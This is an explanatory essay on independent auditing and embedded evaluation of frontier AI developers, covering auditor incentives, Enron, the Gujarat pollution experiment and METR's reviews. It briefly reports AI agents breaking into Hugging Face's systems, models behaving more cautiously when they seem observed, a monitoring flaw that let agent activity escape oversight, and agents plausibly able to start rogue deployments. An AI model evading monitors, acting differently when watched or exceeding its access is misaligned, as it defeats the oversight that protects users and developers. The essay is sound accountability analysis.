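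Real reviews don't always fit a single level of the scale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), describes one in which a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its AI agents. The review was as short as an AAL-1 audit, but the access was much deeper. METR found that changing one setting could make an agent's activity likely to escape monitoring, a flaw that an outsider without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have struggled to find.

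The scale also mostly covers deception by the company, but the model itself may behave differently for an auditor. Even an honest company couldn't prevent this by opening its records. For example, Krywko reports that the models in the Transluce experiments tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab.

### What a clean report is worth

The value of a clean report depends on how likely a problem was beforehand, how often the auditor finds problems, and how often it reports them. If 20 of 100 developers are seriously breaching their safety commitments and the auditor never raises a false alarm, the other 80 all get clean reports.

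| | Finds half, reports everything | Finds nine in ten, reports everything | Finds nine in ten, reports 30% of what it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches found | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Breaches reported | 10 | 18 | 5.4 |
| Companies in breach with a clean report | 10 | 2 | 14.6 |
| All clean reports | 90 | 82 | 94.6 |
| Chance of a breach after a clean report | 10 ÷ 90 ≈ 11% | 2 ÷ 82 ≈ 2.4% | 14.6 ÷ 94.6 ≈ 15% |

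In general, if *p* is the chance of a breach before the audit, *d* the share of breaches the auditor finds and *r* the share of those it reports, the chance of a breach after a clean report is *p*(1 − *dr*) ÷ (1 − *pdr*). This depends on the auditor's skill and candour only through their product, *dr*. The skilled auditor who stays silent about most findings, perhaps to keep the client, is therefore less useful than the mediocre one who reports everything. To be equally useful, the skilled auditor would have to report about 56% of its findings.

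The 20% breach rate is an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure. If 60% of developers were in breach, a clean report from the auditor that finds half of breaches would still leave a 43% chance of a breach. False alarms would matter too, though mostly for companies with bad reports. At the 20% rate, if that auditor also wrongly accused one in ten of the 80 compliant developers, 8 of its 18 bad reports would be false, but the chance of a breach after a clean report would rise only from 11% to 12%.

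The calculation also treats all breaches as equally easy to find. A company would probably try hardest to hide the worst ones, so a clean report may be stronger evidence against minor breaches than against serious ones. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' standard warns that auditors can't ordinarily put a number on their level of assurance. Such calculations are useful for comparing auditors, but an auditor shouldn't put a figure like "2.4%" in a report.

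### Why conclusions expire

An audit describes a company during the period the auditor examined, and its conclusions go out of date. The company may later change the system, which is called configuration drift. Customers may start using a model to run their email when the auditor tested it as a chatbot. Attackers also find new methods, so a safeguard can become weaker even if nobody changes it.

Suppose the better auditor's clean report leaves a 2.4% chance of a breach, and there is a 2% chance each month that a new breach appears and nobody fixes it. The chance of a breach is then about 8% after three months, 14% after six and 23% after a year (1 − 0.976 × 0.98¹² ≈ 0.23), which is higher than the 20% chance before the audit. The monthly figure is invented, but a fairly low rate of change is enough to cancel the confidence gained from a good audit within a year.

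### Annual, triggered and continuous checks

Illinois will require developers with revenue above $500 million to have a yearly compliance audit from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). A fixed schedule is easy to budget for, and it lets auditors check whether the company corrected the faults found the year before. Annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release. But a company could release and replace a model between two audits, and it has time to tidy its records before each one.

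Auditors are scarce, and reviews triggered by an event use their time when the risk has changed. The event might be a much more capable model, new permissions for AI agents, or an incident. The Illinois law also has triggers, but they require reports from the developer. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, developers must publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents.

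Charnock and colleagues point out that many triggers are visible only inside the company, so the auditor depends on the company to announce them. A review after an incident may also come too late to prevent harm, and it's hard to predict how long one will take. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in but spent six.

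An audit gives less confidence when the company alone chooses the timing, because it can ask for one when it expects a good result. Surprise visits take that choice away from the company. Food inspectors and international nuclear inspectors already use them to see normal conditions instead of a prepared display.

People use "continuous monitoring" to mean two different things. One is software that records every change to a system and raises an alarm when the settings no longer match the audited ones. It would have caught the loosened filter within minutes, but it can only catch changes that somebody thought to measure. The other is a team of reviewers who stay at the company, as at American nuclear plants, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors. Charnock and colleagues think that AI is changing fast enough to justify such a team already. They accept that it would tie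 up scarce reviewers and could make them too friendly with the company.

Monitoring real use might also help with models that behave well only in tests. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce objected that having people read random samples doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, so auditors will need deliberate tests as well as samples of ordinary use.

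Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as its rate of change requires. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases when they happen, and leave filters and other settings to automated monitoring. This is more sensible than using one schedule for everything, because filter settings change so often that an annual audit of them would be nearly useless, while governance changes too slowly to justify daily interviews about the board.

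### Conditions in the report

An auditor can also state when readers should stop relying on its conclusion. For the biological safeguards in the earlier example, the auditor might limit its opinion to one version of the model, with the filter at a stated sensitivity, on the public product only. The opinion would lapse after six months, or sooner if the company retrained the model, loosened the filter or connected a new tool. Under what Brundage and colleagues call live certification, a public record would show the opinion as flagged or downgraded as soon as any of these happened.

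It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system should cancel an audit opinion. If every small update did, the opinion might last only a week, but if only "major" changes did, a company could make many minor ones that add up to a major change and still keep its certificate. Auditors could reduce this problem by comparing each new version with the one they audited instead of with the previous version, but the field has no agreed threshold for how large a difference should cancel the opinion.

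### Levels as advertising

Stated levels should help an insurer or a bank, which can require at least AAL-2, but they may mislead other people. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the warning is plausible because companies already advertise certificates for AI products. The Cloud Security Alliance lets companies certified under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, display a trustmark in its public registry. KPMG publicised its own AIUC-1 certification as evidence of how it governs its technology.

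These certificates are not necessarily weak, since AIUC-1 involves attacks on the agent every quarter. But a badge doesn't show how much the auditor verified or what it concluded. A developer could truthfully advertise that it had "achieved AAL-1", and few customers would realise that the auditor had accepted most of the company's statements without checking them. A developer could also truthfully advertise AAL-3 without mentioning that the report was damning.

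Dropping the levels wouldn't solve this, because companies would say "independently audited" instead, which is even vaguer. It would be better to forbid companies to quote a level without the conclusion, the expiry date and a plain warning like the one accountants must give. The levels would also need more precise definitions. Brundage and colleagues call their descriptions preliminary sketches, so at present two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both call it AAL-2.

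## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor's willingness to report what it finds depends partly on what the company can do to it afterwards.

### The parts of independence

An auditor can belong to a separate organisation and still have plenty of reasons to please the company. Suppose it discovers that an engineer loosened a safety filter and nobody repeated the tests. Several things could affect whether this appears in the report:

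- **Selection.** A developer that picks its own auditor can look for one that has gone easy on others.
- **Payment.** Whoever sets the fee can raise or cut it next year.
- **Dismissal.** The company may be able to end the contract, or cut off the auditor's access, which has much the same effect.
- **Other business.** The auditor's firm may sell the company consulting or buy its products. If its consultants helped design the filter, as in a case Desai warns about, the firm is checking its own work.
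- **Movement of staff.** The lead auditor may have run the filter team last year, or hope to work there next year.
- **Shared outlook.** An auditor who has the same friends and beliefs as the company's staff may too easily accept their explanation that the change was harmless.

An auditor can do well on some of these and badly on others. A charity that takes no money from developers, for example, still needs their permission to see anything.

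### Why the auditee-pays model rewards leniency

In the auditee-pays model, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market that worked differently.

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $300,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. A harsh report has a 50% chance of losing the firm the contract, an expected cost of $750,000. A lenient report has a 5% chance of causing a scandal that would cost the firm $5 million, an expected cost of $250,000. The firm can therefore expect to gain $500,000 by being lenient. Honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure rose above 15%, or if a scandal cost more than $15 million. These numbers are invented, but the same incentive will exist whenever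 repeat business is valuable and exposure is unlikely.

Letting developers choose and pay their auditors can favour leniency even if every auditor is honest. Ten honest auditors will disagree about how serious a loosened filter is, and a developer that talks to all ten can hire the least worried one. Stricter auditors then get less work. A rule against bribes wouldn't prevent this, because no bribe is involved.

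The usual defence of the model is that auditors need a good reputation, since nobody would pay for the opinion of a firm known to approve everything. Duflo and colleagues accept that this gives auditors better incentives in markets with only a few big firms, but add that in recent American history reputation hasn't been enough without a regulator.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron from the 1980s until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen approved Enron's accounts every year, including years when Enron used a network of partnerships to keep debts and losses out of them. A few weeks before the bankruptcy, Enron admitted that it had overstated four years of profits by nearly $600 million.

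Andersen had almost every kind of tie listed above. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, and Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen employee. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account.

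Enron provided well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than from angering Enron. But Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office, and the career of the partner in charge of the audit depended on keeping it. A firm's concern for its reputation may do little to restrain the individuals who sign its reports. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

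Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed several of the arrangements between listed companies and their auditors:

- Auditors may no longer sell an audit client certain other services, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial systems.
- A committee of independent directors must hire, pay and oversee the auditor, instead of the managers whose accounts it checks.
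- The partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years.
- A firm can't audit a company if the chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year.

The act also created a board to oversee auditors, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but that Congress didn't adopt the idea.

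### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required certain highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the regulator. Auditors could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any who filed a false report. But plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

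Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
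3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but in the back-checks, 59% exceeded it.

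| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, as a share of all readings | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest firms.

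About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants account for some of the average effect, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

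The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Those plants faced the greatest risk of punishment if an auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when it was only slightly over. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them.

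Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test random assignment, central payment and back-checks separately, so the experiment can't show which part of the reform produced the effect. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If a fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses it, the plant can still look for a lenient one. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still skip the measurements, or take a bribe.

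Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. However, the bonus began for every plant under the new system at once, so something else could have caused the jump. The Gujarat results do not prove that a central fund works by itself.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If a regulator assigned six auditors to five developers at random, each auditor could expect to audit the same developer again soon and would still have some reason to keep it happy. Changing auditors frequently would also waste a lot of time, because an auditor may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in fields where getting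 to know a client takes a lot of work.

The back-checks worked because two competent people who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. AI auditors have no comparable way to measure some of the most serious risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Two auditors could disagree about that without either being lenient, and a bonus for agreeing with the second auditor might just encourage the first to guess what the second will conclude.

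Other parts of an AI audit are easier for a second team to verify. The team can check whether a test log exists, rerun a test on the same version of the model, or retry an attack that supposedly failed. A regulator could back-check these parts and leave experts to debate judgements about loss of control openly.

The old system in Gujarat was also extraordinarily bad, so there was a lot to improve. AI evaluators often seem eager to find problems, so reforming how they are paid might help less. That could change as more commercial firms enter the market.

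### The dispute over today's evaluators

Developers currently choose their own reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners, but this system would also let a developer choose a weak reviewer if it wanted one.

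Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Yet according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay its evaluator, Accenture, directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. A damning report on Claude could embarrass Accenture because it relies on Claude so heavily.

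Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, it would be well under 1% of Accenture's revenue. That is only mildly reassuring, because Enron's fees were also well under 1% of Andersen's revenue. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

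METR avoids the payment problem by relying on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it had not accepted payment from frontier labs for running evaluations. Developers have, however, given it access to their models and free use of them, and critics object to its other ties.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects to where the donations come from and argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up supposedly independent evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies and their inspectors had the same backers.

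Another objection is that people move between developers and evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Its employment check is whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses people who have just left the developer or are about to join it. A member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in November 2026 was discussing a job there, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to this check. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

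The standard also doesn't expressly stop one developer from controlling another developer's evaluator. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Bak-Coleman found no public information on whether the investment gives Anthropic any control. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

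*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it worry about AI causing human extinction. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

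METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that former lab employees are well suited to judging models. Barnes adds that METR needs people who understand current safety research, so it has to hire from the same pool as the labs. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and discloses conflicts it can't remove. Its test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

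These replies are stronger on some points than others. METR reported a serious flaw in Anthropic's monitoring, which is evidence that it will criticise a company it has ties to. Past employment also gives an evaluator useful knowledge, but talks about a future job don't, and it seems easy enough to remove anyone having them from the evaluation.

A shared outlook is harder to address, partly because critics worry about opposite mistakes. An evaluator with friends at a lab may judge it too leniently, while one who expects AI to cause extinction may exaggerate that risk and neglect fraud or discrimination. The same report could contain both mistakes. The best protection is probably to use several evaluators with different views and have them show their reasoning.

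### Other ways to choose and pay

Most of the alternatives fix only some of these problems.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator, perhaps by lot | The developer, at a fixed rate | The government may want something from the developer |
| Levy on developers | Whoever runs the fund | All developers, perhaps by revenue | Developers may lobby over who runs the fund |
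| Payment by insurers or customers | The insurer or customer | The same | They care mainly about their own losses |
| Philanthropy | Usually the developer, by granting access | Donors | Donors may own shares in AI companies |
| Cooling-off periods | No change | No change | Fewer experts are eligible |

Assigning auditors and funding them through a levy would work best together, as in Gujarat. Money is probably not the main obstacle. If developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.01% levy would raise $10 million a year, enough for several audits at AAL-2. It is harder to decide whom to trust to choose the auditor. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest* notes that the US government already has power over AI companies through contracts, chip export licences and antitrust cases. An administration could send a hostile auditor to a company it disliked. Picking at random from a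 list of qualified auditors would make this harder, as long as the list was fair.

Taxpayers could also help pay for auditing. In *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, the US agency NTIA favours more federal support for independent auditing, including research money and computing power. It also wants the government to be able to run evaluations itself as a backstop.

Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if an auditor misses a problem that leads to a claim. But they also compete for the developer's business, and no insurer could cover the losses from a true catastrophe. Customers want accurate audits too, though each would prefer that someone else pay for them. Credit ratings offer some evidence that the payer matters. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared a rating agency paid by the companies it rated with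 one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

An evaluator funded by donations can criticise a developer without losing a fee, but *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that METR still depends on companies for access. Donations may also become less independent of developers. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and they come from the same effective altruism network that funds much AI safety research. They haven't named recipients, but an evaluator that took this money could receive less of it if its report lowered Anthropic's share price.

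A cooling-off period would stop people from reviewing a company they had recently left. A four-year period like the one at *PNAS* is probably too long for a field that changes this fast, because it would exclude anyone who had worked at the developer since ChatGPT came out. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a milder rule for their medical guideline panels. According to Bak-Coleman, a panel member with a relevant company tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former employee of the developer explain how its systems work, but leave the conclusions to someone else.

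## Embedded reviewers and the right to publish findings

In embedded evaluation, an outside reviewer works inside an AI company for weeks or months, with nearly the same access as its staff. The reviewer might have a desk, a company laptop and an account on the internal chat system. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised this kind of access in September 2026, and much of the argument since has been about what the reviewers may publish.

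### How it differs from an audit

Suppose an engineer loosens a safety filter and three colleagues object in a chat channel. An auditor who visits six months later will probably get the change log but may never learn about the argument, because nobody thinks to hand over the chat. An embedded reviewer can read the chat the same afternoon and ask the engineer about it in person.

An auditor judges a company against stated criteria and owes a conclusion to the people who rely on the report. An embedded reviewer's contract with the company determines which questions the reviewer asks and how much the public gets to read, and there may be no criteria to judge against. METR, for instance, has asked whether AI agents inside AI companies could start running without anyone's permission. The answer is worth knowing, but no company passes or fails, so none has to act on it.

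Cotra, who works at METR, defends this kind of open-ended research. Companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, so Cotra wants outsiders to produce evidence about the risk first, as scientists would. This argument seems right for loss of control but is less convincing for questions an auditor could settle today, such as whether staff ran the biology test before a release.

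Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum that runs from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to a large body of auditors with more independence but less access. This trade-off exists because companies give deep access only to people who have accepted their terms. A law could give the same access to auditors who haven't accepted them.

### The pilot that companies could leave

METR's pilot *Frontier Risk Report* covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. The pilot was only partly embedded. METR seems to have worked mostly from what the companies shared, though it also drew on a METR employee's three weeks inside Anthropic.

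METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make one highly robust against security measures and monitoring, but METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on some of its earlier agreements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR noted a cut only if it considered the cut highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

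A company could also leave without any announcement until it had approved the use of its information. Suppose ten companies join a review like this, three have a serious flaw, and two of those three leave after seeing their private reports. The public report then covers eight companies, one of them flawed. Although every sentence in the report is accurate, readers would think that about 13% of companies have a serious flaw, when the true figure is 30%.

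METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement. It pushed back on few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Cutting such claims is reasonable, but cutting only the unflattering ones would bias a report in the companies' favour.

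METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the pilot the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks to date, which may well be true. METR also says that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it deserves credit for telling readers about the silent exits.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach. The researchers could examine only seven questions, which they had agreed on with OpenAI beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, so they had to rely on other evidence, presumably company records and what staff told them. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

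The researchers found that several human design decisions had contributed to the breach. But the seven questions didn't cover governance or how the behaviour arose in training, and an investigator who agrees on the questions before seeing the evidence has trouble following up surprises.

METR's *Updates* list its proposal of 28 July 2026, about a month before the investigators' report, on which questions an outside investigation should answer, what access it might need and how researchers should share the findings.

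OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outside investigators in, since the breach didn't trigger California's incident-reporting rule. The report let readers check more than most reviews do. It included an appendix on methods, though not the investigators' prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader's interpretation of the report is about as good as Cotra's own. That judgment can only apply to the evidence that fitted the seven questions and that OpenAI didn't remove.

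### METR inside Anthropic

The longest of the four reviews, at Anthropic, ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR contributed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment but again got free use of the company's models.

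On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Akinai's Japanese-language report *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access* (2026) says that six METR staff have company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speed-up came from AI doing part of the research. If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has safeguards for them. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates, in which 1 means the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025:

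| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth in the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same growth, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
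| Share of the current speed-up due to AI | A majority, perhaps 80% |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Readers have the numbers they need to debate these explanations, but METR's overall judgement depended heavily on evidence they can't see.

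According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

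Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential material could help its competitors move faster. This reason has merit, because if the evidence would teach competitors how to speed up their research, publishing it would add to the danger that METR was trying to measure. But the same facts are worth a lot of money to Anthropic, and an outsider can't tell whether a particular cut was made for safety or for commercial advantage.

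METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers most need to see the evidence when competent reviewers could reach different conclusions from it. Many people seem to have relied on the result anyway. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner.

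### What METR could see in the private risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then.

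*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speed-up of just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

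Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The public statement may therefore have been literally true, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic was. Someone who read only the public version could not have noticed this, so the case is one of the better arguments for embedded access.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so METR's criticism may not have prompted it.

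In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that AI was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crude, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

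Anthropic then planned changes to its report, and METR wrote an updated review to reflect them. METR published both reviews and recommended the original. Other reviewers should do the same, because readers can then see what the company got wrong before the errors were corrected.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

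The agreements are only a few weeks old, so it is too early to judge them by their findings. An earlier visit is somewhat encouraging. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

Delaying publication by a week gives the company time to repair a fault before attackers read about it, which is standard practice in computer security, but a delay of three months might mean that the report describes models the company has already replaced. A reviewer can in principle refuse a request for delay, but one who hopes to come back next year has a reason to agree. A fixed limit, such as 30 days, would remove some of that pressure.

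Having four assessors should help if they examine overlapping questions, because one can notice what another missed or left out. If each has a separate scope, OpenAI will have only one opinion on each subject.

### The negotiations over publication

The terms of these contracts were in dispute throughout the autumn. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

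On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum responded with an open letter. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists its conditions:

- Evaluators should have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors.
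- They should be able to speak to the board and other governing bodies without obstruction.
- They should be free to publish their results.
- The company shouldn't retaliate against them.
- Each company should admit several evaluators with different perspectives and specialities.

The forum's members include METR and AVERI, which would benefit from these terms, but any auditor would want most of them. Access to the board is especially useful, because a reviewer who can't publish a finding could at least tell the directors, who have the power to delay a release. A ban on retaliation would be harder to enforce, because a company that changes evaluators the next year can easily say it wanted a fresh view.

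The private talks went less smoothly than the public promises suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, based mainly on two anonymous people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings might reveal trade secrets and that embedded reviewers might take what they learned to a competitor. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the reviewers at work and barring reviewers from working inside two companies at once.

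Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that reviewers can disclose large cuts.

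Anthropic says that evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish. Awkwardly, this leaves Accenture, which Anthropic pays, less free to criticise it in public than METR, which it doesn't pay. A new firm could misunderstand what it sees, but Anthropic could correct mistakes in a published reply without having to approve the report.

Stan also mentions a contract seen by Reuters with much more generous terms than those METR has described. According to its text, the AI companies that have adopted it let reviewers publish even confidential details without asking permission. It is unclear how widely companies use it.

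The fear of leaks is reasonable, because a small non-profit that holds secrets from several AI companies is an obvious target. METR says in its account of how it protects confidential information (2026) that it limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Even so, METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its infrastructure. It believes they got no sensitive information.

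The proposed remedies also have drawbacks. Employees may be less frank with a reviewer if a colleague is present. Barring individuals from working inside two companies at once seems tolerable, but barring organisations from doing so would be much worse. METR has reviewed both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other groups could replace it at either.

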